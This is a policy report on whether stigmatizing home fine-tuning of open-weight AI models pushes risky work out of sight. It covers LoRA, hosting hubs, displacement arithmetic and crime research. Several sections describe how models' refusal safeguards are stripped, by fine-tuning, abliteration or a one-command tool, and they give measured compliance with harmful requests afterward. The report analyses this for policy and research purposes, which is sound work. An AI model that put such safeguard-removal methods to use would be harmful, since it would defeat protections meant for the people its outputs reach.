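# Does stigmatizing home fine-tuning of open AI models push risky work out of sight?

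## What is home fine-tuning, and how is it discouraged?

Home fine-tuning is the practice of downloading an AI model that someone else trained, training it a little further on one's own computer, and using or sharing the result. It grew into a hobby in the early 2020s, when companies began to publish capable image and language models for anyone to download and researchers found cheap ways to retrain them. Hobbyists include illustrators, translators, writers of interactive fiction, and people who strip models of their safeguards. Removing safeguards has drawn much of the public criticism, and journalists, model-sharing websites, payment firms and legislators now discourage the hobby in different ways.

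### Weights and how to change them

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which it acquires during training. The model puts whatever a user types through a long series of multiplications by these weights to produce an answer or a picture. Its knowledge, its tone and its tendency to refuse certain requests all depend on the same weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where customers send requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, distinguish this from "open source", which also requires open code, adequate documentation of the training data and a permissive licence. Few models meet this stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers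 sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the training data information that the usual definition of open source requires, so hobbyists normally get a model without full information about how it was made.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A program repeatedly shows the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the difference. Because the model can already write or draw, a modest number of examples is often enough to change how it does so. The basic method can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory and storage. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, this way took 1.2 terabytes of memory, and that each retrained copy took up 350 gigabytes of storage.

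Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. Take one of the model's tables of weights, a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning learns a correction of the same size. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is very small. In GPT-3, d and k can both be 12,288, so a full correction to one such matrix contains about 151 million numbers. With r set to 4, A and B together contain 98,304. B starts out filled with zeros, so the correction has no effect until training changes B. The method rests on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. The results supported this, as Hu and colleagues matched or beat the quality of full fine-tuning on the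 models they tested. By correcting only some of GPT-3's matrices, they cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing one copy of GPT-3 and a hundred such files would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

LoRA alone did not make it practical to fine-tune GPT-3 at home, since training still took 350 gigabytes of graphics memory. Home fine-tuning became practical after developers published much smaller models and researchers learned to store each weight with fewer digits, a form of compression called quantization. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) cites a technique that combines quantization with LoRA and needs one-fifteenth of the memory. Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues examined have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and can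 likely run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster. At four bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model occupies 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on the graphics card of an ordinary gaming computer.

Hobbyists call the small correction file itself "a LoRA". Anyone who has the base model can load a LoRA on top of it, remove that LoRA or swap in another. According to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had already made hundreds of thousands of them for language and image models.

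Nobody can recall such a file after publication. The developer of a closed model can correct it overnight, suspend a customer or switch the service off. Miller and colleagues write that when open weights are on a private machine, no outside organization can limit or oversee what the user does. A website that deletes a model stops new downloads there, but existing copies still work, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. Reporting from Taipei in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, 何 (2026) wrote that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, raised the same worry about models without safeguards, namely that whoever releases a model loses control of it. LoRA files are even harder to manage because they are small, and people can share a file of a few dozen megabytes in a private chat group about as easily as a video clip.

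### What hobbyists make, and how many there are

A hobbyist here means a person who fine-tunes or modifies open-weight models outside any employer or institution, for interest or a small income. Most of what hobbyists publish is harmless, and much of it is mundane. Image-makers train LoRAs on a few dozen pictures so that a general model will reproduce a painting style, a costume or a cartoon character. Role-play fans adapt language models to stay in character through long improvised stories. Others compress large models to run on cheaper machines, and many people use this work without noticing it.

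Language work is the example that defenders of the hobby like best, and with some reason. Chan and colleagues, who are mainly worried about misuse, nonetheless count minority languages among the benefits of cheap fine-tuning, since no central developer is likely to maintain hundreds of local versions of its model and volunteer groups might. Mozilla gives the case of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. (The broadcaster is an institution and so falls outside the definition of a hobbyist, but the tools and the motive are much the same.)

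Safeguard-stripped models are open-weight models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Their makers usually call them "uncensored". Models learn to refuse through training, and further modification can undo this. In 2023, Chan and colleagues described the usual safeguards as fragile and easy to remove. Writers of violent or sexual fiction want these models because they are tired of refusals, and security professionals use them to study weaknesses in software. Criminals have uses for them too. The risks have grown as the base models have improved. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*, reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model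 complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

Hobbyists meet and trade on hosting hubs, websites where people publish and download models. Civitai is a large hub for image models. Hugging Face is the largest for models of every kind, and its statistics give the best available idea of the hobby's size. In a report on the spring of 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for the previous year. Both figures had nearly doubled. Roughly half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular, about 0.01 percent of the total, accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads.

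These figures have changed quickly. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese account of the hub's fall report, puts the number of public models at over 3 million. According to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), the summer report found that 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, far above the "about half" reported in the spring. So large a jump within months probably reflects a change in how Hugging Face counted, but by either figure the typical published model has very few users.

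None of these numbers is a count of hobbyists. The 13 million users include students, university laboratories and companies, and over 30 percent of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts. 凤凰网 reported that software agents created about one in seven new repositories, the folders in which the site stores models and other projects, in September 2026. The share of downloads that goes to models from independent or unaffiliated developers is a better sign of the hobby's importance. Hugging Face puts that share at 17 percent before 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. Much of it comes from individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and republish large companies' models, and who therefore influence what ordinary users can run. People also download models stripped of their safeguards. In late October 2026, one "uncensored" image model with 2.18 million downloads was among the trending entries on Hugging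 Face's *Models* page.

### The forms of pressure

Public condemnation is the easiest form of pressure to apply and often the first. In July 2026 a European watchdog reported that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) brought the finding to a wider audience. In November Stokel-Walker drew attention to the thousands of safeguard-stripped models on the same site. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security firm CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic", and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, described the collection as "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Such criticism mostly names the host, which has a reputation to protect, and reaches hobbyists through the host's response. Hugging Face has had more reason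 to respond since the chipmaker Nvidia bought it.

The host discourages home fine-tuning mainly by removing models. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and in early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same maker, advertised as "unrestricted", stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Removal takes away an audience and a convenient place to store large files, but it doesn't delete copies already on private disks. According to Hugging Face's figures, interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so a host that takes two months to decide will often delete a file after most of the people who wanted it have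 downloaded it.

Payment firms can pressure a hub that sells subscriptions or lets makers earn money from their work, because the hub depends on them to process card payments. If they dislike its content, they can refuse to serve it. The hub must then change its rules or find another way to take money, a choice that Civitai faced in 2025. Hobbyists may never deal with the payment firm and may learn of its objections only when the hub's rules change.

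Licence terms rely on contract and copyright law. A developer can publish weights on condition that nobody uses them for certain purposes, and users who ignore the condition lose their permission to use them. Such restrictions conflict with the standard definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour. They are also hard to enforce against individuals, because a licensor normally can't see what happens on a home computer. Licences can also serve a community's own ends. The Māori recordings that Mozilla describes, for example, have a licence designed to keep them with the people who gave them.

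Finally, the law can forbid making, sharing or using particular models, and only the law can impose fines or prison. Legislators can punish an act, such as producing sexual images of a real person without consent, place duties on hosts, or restrict open weights altogether. The United States government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and, in Mozilla's words, "declined it".

### Stigma and rules

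Any of these instruments can enforce a rule against a harmful act, and can also carry stigma, which is public disapproval of a kind of person. A hobbyist who never commits the act is in good standing under the rule but can still be stigmatized for belonging to the group.

In its October removal, Hugging Face applied a rule about what a model is for. The company acted against one model with a declared harmful purpose, and the maker kept their account and other work. One can object that the company applied the rule unevenly, or that it drew the line in the wrong place, since a maker may be able to escape the rule by writing a blander description.

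A programming forum would be stigmatizing home fine-tuning if it expelled everyone who had ever published an "uncensored" model. The ban would catch a person who sells tools for extortion, but also a novelist whose model writes murder scenes and a security researcher who tests a client's network, and neither of those two could get back in by promising to harm nobody. This example is invented because the best-documented pressure on the hobby has so far fallen more on files and hosts than on hobbyists themselves. Woodward's remark about "the bad guys" is closer to stigma, since it casts suspicion on whoever gathers around a type of model, but Woodward also accepts, in the account by 何, that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. The dispute is partly about vocabulary. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, calls them "censorship"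 and says that a model without them is merely "an answering machine". Weidmann also maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but this is difficult to check, and Weidmann has an interest in saying so.

In practice the two overlap. If a rule is vague, or a host enforces it by guessing at motives, a whole community can feel accused, and a hobbyist who cannot tell which models are acceptable may treat the entire hub as hostile. The argument that pressure drives people away therefore depends on how hobbyists perceive it as well as on what the people applying it intended.

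This report examines the claim that stigmatizing home fine-tuning raises the total risk because hobbyists who would otherwise work openly move to private chats, invitation-only archives and sites without content rules, where fewer people can notice or restrain dangerous work. The opposing claim is that stigma lowers the total risk because many people stop or never start, and those who persist lose the audience, convenience and easy access to models that the large hubs gave them.

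Chan and colleagues reason that some people already have a motive to do harm, and that cheaper and easier fine-tuning will lead more of them to act. By the same logic, anything that makes the work more troublesome should deter some of them. Woodward distinguishes between a determined criminal removing a model's safeguards, which can be done without help, and someone giving the finished product to everyone with an internet connection. Yet Chan and colleagues also worry about oversight, since testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time and money and its developers may be anonymous. Pressure that persuades more hobbyists to hide their names would make that problem worse.

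## Under what conditions would discouraging it raise risk?

Discouraging home fine-tuning raises total risk only if the hobbyists who continue elsewhere add more harm than others prevent by quitting. The argument that this happens has five steps: some hobbyists continue despite the pressure; they leave the large hubs; norms are weaker where they settle; researchers, hosts and authorities see less of what they do; and the added harm exceeds the harm that the pressure prevented. Arguments about displacement often leave out the last step, but even if the first four hold, total harm can still fall if enough other hobbyists quit.

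### Who argues this about AI

Few writers on AI argue that discouraging risky work hides it and thereby raises risk. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, comes closest in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which compares three policies. In the first, governments restrict open weights and offer no alternative, so demand moves to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smugglers, where auditors lose sight of it. In the second, governments also subsidize access to monitored cloud computers, which keeps more of the activity auditable, though people who want to avoid oversight still leave. The third, which Gomes favours, keeps weights open and builds checks into the chips that run them.

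The evidence in the paper comes mostly from the chip trade and from offices. Between October 2024 and May 2025, a smuggling network got at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors past American export controls. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Prohibition evidently leaves some demand in place, but neither figure shows how many people complied, and a single disobedient employee can put a company among the 69 percent. A ministry or a company is also in a different position from an illustrator who feels unwelcome on a website. Gomes concludes, more cautiously than the paper's title, that restriction alone "may reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk", which could be true of a policy that cut risk a little.

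Other writers each support only one step of the argument. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run language models themselves, records the view that "enforcement becomes pointless" once weights are public. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) gives a technical reason to expect people to continue despite discouragement, which is that local fine-tuning is easy and effective enough to limit what model developers can do against deepfakes. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns of "hidden" models, which have dangerous abilities but have not been reported, registered or licensed in the country where they are used. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) defends open weights by arguing that a broad community can examine them, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. By the same reasoning, a model that circulates only in a private chat gets little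 of that scrutiny. Much of the public case against restriction is about other issues, such as the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI, a concern raised in Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, accepts that outlawing models that fail a safety assessment would drive them underground. MacCarthy counts this as a benefit, because ordinary companies and users would find the models as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. MacCarthy also cites the opposing view of AI reporter Tony Peng, that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Both writers expect that the people who carry on would be worse than those who stop. They disagree about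 how much harm a ban would prevent among everyone else, and how well determined users could manage without the large platforms.

### The break-even point

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement precise. Set total harm before the pressure at 1, and suppose for now that every hobbyist causes an equal part of it. A share d of them quit. A share m move to less visible spaces, where each causes k times as much harm as before (k is the displacement multiplier). The rest stay and behave as they always did. Total harm becomes

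(1 − d − m) + mk = 1 − d + m(k − 1)

This is less than 1 only if

m(k − 1) < d

or, put another way, if k is below 1 + d/m. The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of quitters to movers and not on the number of movers alone. If 30 percent quit and 10 percent move, the break-even k is 4, so movers would have to become more than four times as harmful before the pressure backfired. If only 5 percent quit and 20 percent move, break-even falls to 1.25, and a modest worsening is enough. When k is below 1, moving itself reduces harm, and pressure helps even if nobody quits.

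Hobbyists differ greatly, though, and the people who quit may not resemble those who move. Let quitters cause q times the average harm and movers p times the average. Quitting then removes dq, the movers' contribution rises from mp to mpk, and total harm falls only if

mp(k − 1) < dq

In the earlier case, 30 percent quit and 10 percent move. If the quitters were mostly harmless (q = 0.2) and the movers were much more harmful than average (p = 3), the quitters would account for 6 percent of the original harm and the movers for 30 percent. Break-even k would drop from 4 to 1.2, although the number of people in each group has not changed.

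| Response to pressure | d | m | q | p | Break-even k | Total harm if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many quit, few move | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Few quit, many move | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| Many harmless people quit, a few harmful ones move | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.24 |

These values are illustrations, not estimates, but they suggest why stigma and rules could have different effects. Disapproval of a whole group probably affects people who publish under their own names and have jobs to protect the most, and an anonymous seller of abusive images the least, so it would tend to give a low q. A rule against a particular harmful act doesn't affect the novelist or the translator. It affects only people with a high q, some of whom will quit. Neither tendency is certain. A payment firm that withdraws from a hub may deter someone who was in it for the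 money, whatever the firm's reasons, and a harmless enthusiast may care enough about the hobby to continue it in a private chat.

The formula also assumes that a person stops causing harm when they quit, so it overstates the benefit of the pressure when they have already published something that nobody can withdraw. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) makes this point about LoRAs that predate Civitai's ban on deepfakes of real people. Quitting prevents only the models a person would have made later, so it may prevent almost no harm if their one notorious LoRA has already spread.

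### What moving does to the harm

The multiplier k combines at least three changes. A hobbyist who moves from a hub with rules to a space without content rules may find encouragement for a project that hub members might have called a bad idea. Harmful work can also continue longer when no researcher or host notices it. The third change, in how many people find and use the result, usually lowers k because a private archive has a smaller audience than Hugging Face.

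Suppose that weaker norms double the harm a mover would do, that slower detection multiplies it by 1.5, and that only 30 percent as many people get hold of the results. Then

k = 2 × 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.9

Each mover is now more reckless and harder to catch, but does slightly less harm than before. Counting only the lost norms and the lost oversight would have given a k of 3.

How many people a model reaches may matter a great deal. Downloads on Hugging Face are concentrated in a few models, so the effect of publishing there depends mostly on whether a model becomes popular. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) calls distribution platforms "key to the accessibility of harmful model capabilities". A search of Civitai and Hugging Face for terms common in the sexual deepfake trade returned more than 29,000 models. The paper notes that the search terms cannot confirm what each model is for, but the count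 indicates roughly how much a casual visitor might find without knowing anyone or joining anything.

Reach matters much less when one user is enough to cause the harm. An undressing tool does harm roughly in proportion to its number of users. A model that helps a skilled intruder break into a hospital's network may need only that one user, and in that case the factor for reach is close to 1 and k is close to 3. An average can also hide rare harms that are catastrophic or irreversible. A smaller audience makes these less likely but no less serious. The same restriction can therefore reduce one kind of harm and increase another.

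The three factors also aren't really independent. A smaller audience contains fewer people who might object or report something, so detection tends to fall along with reach. People who move don't necessarily go somewhere harder to observe, either. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would push startups toward a handful of proprietary services. The Initiative objects to this because it raises prices and hands power to large companies, but it would improve observability, since the developer of a closed model can see what its customers ask for. A hobbyist who gives up local models for a closed one counts as a mover in the formula, but with a k that is probably well below 1.

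### Newcomers

The arithmetic so far covers only people who were already in the hobby when the pressure began. Hobbies also lose members for ordinary reasons and replace them. Pressure that has little effect on established members may still deter beginners, who have invested nothing in the hobby and may never hear of it if it has left the public sites.

In the table's second case, few quit, many move and total harm rises by 15 percent. If a fifth of hobbyists drop out every year anyway, an equal number used to join, and the pressure halves recruitment, the hobby will be 10 percent smaller after one year than it would have been, and 18 percent smaller after two. A loss of about 13 percent cancels the initial rise (1.15 × 0.87 ≈ 1), so total harm would fall below its original level during the second year. This assumes that the missing newcomers would have been as harmful as everyone else. If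 they would mostly have drawn cartoon characters, their absence does little for safety, and the hobby loses people who might later have moderated forums or tested models.

Some evidence comes from the market for "booters", websites that sell attacks that knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined a global police operation against booters and judged its effects on attacks limited, although the type of attack most closely linked to them fell significantly in all four datasets. Attitudes had changed more. On Hack Forums, a site for less skilled cybercriminals, interest in booters was waning, users saw more risk in them, and there was no longer significant evidence that people thought them legal. This shift developed over about five years, and the paper cannot attribute it directly to police action. Booters are also plainly criminal, whereas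 most fine-tuning is not. Still, the finding fits the idea that pressure discourages casual and inexperienced people even when determined people carry on.

### What criminologists have found

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because critics of crime prevention often say that burglars and drug dealers will just move elsewhere. They also study the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in places the prevention effort didn't target. This can happen because offenders overestimate how far a crackdown extends, or because a new target takes more effort than it is worth. In Bennett and Wright's *Burglars on Burglary* (1984), only 43 percent of the burglars they interviewed said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a break-in.

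Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras that make an offence harder or riskier. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the evaluations' 574 separate checks for side effects, and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain in the target area. The simple break-even condition makes the same comparison. Harm in the target area falls by d + m and harm elsewhere rises by mk, so the rise is smaller than the fall exactly when m(k − 1) is less than d.

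The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers coded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and recommends treating the figures as a general guide. The figures cover some kinds of displacement much better than others. Checks for movement to another place found it 23 percent of the time. Only 14 percent of checks looked for a switch to different targets, and 33 percent of those found one. Only 5 percent looked for a shift to different times, and 36 percent of those found one. Evaluators may have looked for these less-checked kinds mainly where they already suspected them, so the higher rates could mislead. Online, however, a change of method is at least as likely as a change of place, as when a maker keeps a model on the same hub by describing it more blandly.

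Later reviews of policing found similar results. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, collected 65 studies of police work concentrated on small high-crime places, 27 of them randomized experiments. Of 78 tests, 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. The average effect was small, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer, though the review mentions one recent study that found modest displacement. *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, which covers 56 studies, also found that the benefits spread to surrounding areas. The largest effects came from working with residents and solving the problems of particular places, while aggressive order maintenance produced no significant reduction. Policing loiterers differs greatly from discouraging hobbyists, but the contrast is a reason not to assume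 that harsher pressure works better. Labeling theorists would add that treating people as deviant can make them behave worse. If so, even those who stay on the hubs might cause more harm.

These findings are evidence against the belief that displacement always cancels the gains. They are a poor guide to how much displacement to expect among hobbyists, because street crime depends on its physical surroundings and sharing a file does not. Braga and colleagues describe a badly lit corner with an abandoned building, close to a busy road, as an ideal spot for a drug market. If the police disrupt that market, the dealers have to find another suitable corner, which may belong to somebody else. A hobbyist can move a file to another site in an afternoon. After the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters in December 2018, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found one of them back among the million most visited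 sites within three days, at an address registered six months earlier. *Monet* (2026) reports that harmful image models moved rapidly to a less moderated archive after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025.

Copying also makes displacement harder to measure. A burglar who moves to the next street leaves the first one, but a model can remain on its old hub while copies appear in two archives and run on thousands of private machines. Policing studies look for displaced crime in the streets around the target area and rely largely on police reports, emergency calls and arrests. The internet has no equivalent surrounding area to check, and activity in a private chat group doesn't generate emergency calls, so a researcher using these methods to study hobbyists could record a large drop in visible activity and miss most of what had moved.

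Large hubs offer free storage, search and, like a street corner, passing traffic. A maker who leaves cannot take that audience along. The criminological evidence is therefore most useful for harms that depend on a large audience, and least useful for those that one person can commit with a file already on disk.

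## Can outsiders see what hobbyists do, and do hobbyists police each other?

Outsiders can see much of what hobbyists publish on the large hubs, but very little of what anyone does with it afterwards. Hobbyists police each other mainly over credit and copying, and much less over harm to people outside the group. The claim that discouragement backfires depends on both points, because a move to private chat can remove only as much oversight and restraint as the hubs provided.

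### What researchers have counted

The fullest count of safeguard-stripped language models is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs. It covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The firm searched the site for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. It found 3,471 original safeguard-stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, and some merged models and training datasets.

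At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61 percent of them published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of the copies. The largest of the three takes requests from the public and has a discussion board with about 3,000 threads. Production of originals sped up after Heretic, Weidmann's tool for removing safeguards, came out in late 2025. The work had required some understanding of a model's internals, and Heretic reduced it to a single command. Makers published about 89 originals a month before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

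Copies make removing a model less effective. After 10a Labs gathered its data, the second-largest copying account disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. The firm writes that downstream copies persist, which is plausible, but it doesn't say how many of that account's 936 files are still available elsewhere.

A label such as "uncensored" doesn't prove that a model will comply with unsafe requests, so Sokhansanj (2025) tested this in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Sokhansanj gave 20 modified models and five unmodified ones 50 unsafe requests, including requests for phishing scripts and vaccine disinformation. On average, the modified models complied at least in part with 80.0 percent of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. GPT-5 judged the answers and agreed with Sokhansanj's judgment on 99 percent of a sample of 300. Size made no consistent difference. Some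 models with 14 billion parameters were as compliant as others with 70 billion, so a hobbyist can choose a model small enough to run at home without losing much compliance.

These figures compare two different groups of models, because the 20 modified models were not simply altered versions of the five. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, compared modified models with their originals. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered from 21 to 78 percent, and abliteration, which finds and deletes the internal signal behind refusals, raised it from 13 to 68 percent. The test was cruder, since it counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, and it covered only a dozen models for each method. Still, the two studies found a similar gap using different prompts and judges.

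Lin and colleagues also found models by starting with models and datasets whose status they knew and tracing which other models had been built from them. They identified one model, whose page had no mention of safeguards, because the page listed a training set known to contain harmful material. They found 11,598 models this way, but their definition is broader than the one used here because it includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral.

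| Study | How it found models | What it counted | Applications classed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Search terms and known makers | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies | 411 of 1,643 |
| Sokhansanj | Search terms | 8,608 repositories | Not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | Search terms, then family links | 11,598 models, some never safeguarded | 14 of 229 |

The last column shows that the two studies differ widely on how many applications built on these models are malicious. Both teams searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Lin and colleagues, who searched first, classed 6 percent of the applications as malicious and described most of the others as benign programs for people to run on their own machines. 10a Labs later classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Its search was much wider, and malicious use may have grown in the meantime,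 but the definitions also differ. All 14 malicious applications in the earlier study were for erotic role-play or storytelling, while the 411 in the 10a Labs study include programs for hacking and fraud. Two security professionals read each program in the earlier study, whereas 10a Labs used a single pass by an AI model and nobody checked the results against human judgment. The 25 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of this work is criminal.

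### What the counts leave out

Keyword searches are good at finding models whose makers want them found. When Lin and colleagues tested keywords alone on models whose status they already knew, they sorted 74 percent correctly, compared with 99 percent when they used family links. Someone who gives a model a bland name and no description can escape a keyword search, and perhaps the family links as well. Searches also return irrelevant models. Sokhansanj's terms included "roleplay", which would bring in models made for harmless interactive fiction. In the 10a Labs search, the AI classifier labeled about 30 percent of the candidates irrelevant, but the firm did not measure the classifier's error rate.

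All three studies of models focus on one site. 10a Labs says it could not see the Chinese hubs ModelScope and Gitee, private repositories, direct downloads, or models that people host themselves. Self-hosting is the home use this report is about.

Download counts are a poor substitute for observing what hobbyists do. The repositories in Sokhansanj's survey had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and a user who rents a new cloud machine each week may download the same file every time. A tenth of the repositories had no download figure.

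Home use is hard to observe whether or not anyone stigmatizes it. A person who downloads a model from Hugging Face and uses it quietly at home is already out of sight. If the same person later gets models from a private archive, outsiders can no longer see a file's description, which models it was derived from, or roughly how popular it is, but they never could see how it was used. Outsiders therefore lose more oversight of people who publish models than of people who only download them.

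Even publishers are only partly visible. Most have an account name and a list of works, and Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts supplied 85.8 percent of the downloads. That makes it easier to talk to the main suppliers or pressure them. But when Sokhansanj searched company records for the person behind one famous account, the search produced only a likely name.

Outsiders can also see some of what happens in less visible spaces. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 relevant listings among 16,106. Twenty promoted applications, and in the others experienced users taught beginners to build substitutes for commercial crime tools. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices...*, studied forums where people make sexual images of others without consent, and report that technically skilled users gravitate to communities such as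 4chan. Researchers can read forums like these if they know where to look, but invitation-only chats are harder to study because somebody has to let them in.

The public and hidden spaces also overlap, since members in the forum listings were recommending models that anyone could download from Hugging Face. The researchers searched that site for the models' names, so they would have missed any that circulate only in private. If Hugging Face stopped supplying these models, the forum members' work would become harder as well as less visible.

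### What creators expect of one another

The best evidence on hobbyists' own rules comes from interviews with 19 people in the United States who make and share image models, reported in *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026). Seventeen of them, including a hair designer, a physiotherapist and several engineers, had other full-time jobs. The interviews lasted 75 to 90 minutes and covered how people worked, what they thought of a set of rules based on Civitai's, and whom they felt responsible to.

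Seventeen of the 19 participants relied heavily on a community. Fourteen of them mainly used a server on Discord, a chat service with public and closed groups, and the other three mostly used the hubs' own channels. Six limited sharing to private channels with a few people they trusted, such as school friends or colleagues. The interviewers recruited largely through Discord and asked participants to pass the invitation on to their private groups, so the proportions may not hold for hobbyists in general. But they suggest that much ordinary hobby activity already takes place in private.

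Creators wanted quick help from people who shared their interests, and one described a group of about fifty as a hundred eyes for spotting errors. They also wanted to show unfinished work without having it stolen, and some liked not having to write the disclaimers they felt obliged to include on a public site. Fear of punishment was not usually the reason. The wish to avoid disclaimers does fit the worry about displacement, since disclaimers tell strangers what a model is for and where it came from.

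These groups have rules and enforce them. A member who copies another's model or sells it without credit can lose membership, a penalty that one creator called "a big step that nobody is ready to take". The rules rarely protect outsiders. Kang and colleagues found that the communities did not strictly prohibit models capable of explicit harm, which hubs formally ban, unless they harmed a member. A member might be expelled for training a model on a fellow member's pictures but not for training one on an actress's face.

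Individual creators were often more careful than their groups. All 19 recognized the harm in models that produce child abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people, and 12 wanted platforms to act decisively against them. Some removed doubtful images from their training data. One tested other people's models before building on them, after coming across harmful ones by accident. Another asked a community whether a model of Muslim women's hairstyles was religiously appropriate before promoting it. Seven objected to strict rules, most of them because they could not guarantee how strangers would use their released models. One had already found pornographic images made with his model. One creator said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences want offensive pictures.

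People who agree to talk to academics about responsibility are probably more scrupulous than the average maker, and the interviewers noticed in pilot sessions that participants wanted to look good. If even this group's communities seldom protected outsiders, less scrupulous ones are unlikely to do better. The interviews don't cover language models, whose makers may have different norms.

This evidence suggests that hub communities have few norms against harming the public, so a hobbyist who leaves a hub for a closed group loses little in that respect. The hobbyist no longer faces the hub's formal policy, to the extent that anyone enforced it, or the chance of a complaint from a stranger. The part of k in the previous section that stands for weaker norms may therefore be close to 1 for many people. It would be higher for a hobbyist who moves to a forum that actively encourages abuse.

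The interviews contain one small example of stigma. A creator who had uploaded harmless models to Civitai was still uneasy about being seen there, because the site held so much sexual material that people might question his work too. He called this "a lingering concern" rather than a concrete fear. The stigma came from the other content on the site, so lax moderation can also push respectable hobbyists out of view.

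### Harm in plain view

Visibility does not seem to restrain people much, even in the most public parts of the largest hub. AI Forensics, the European watchdog behind the July 2026 finding on undressing tools, examined Hugging Face's Spaces, which are free demonstrations that run in a web browser and require no skill. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes how the group took the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had an AI model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent of these checked their output for explicit material, and none checked the text or photographs that users submitted. A check would have been easy to add, because the few Spaces that had one mostly used a ready-made function that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion.

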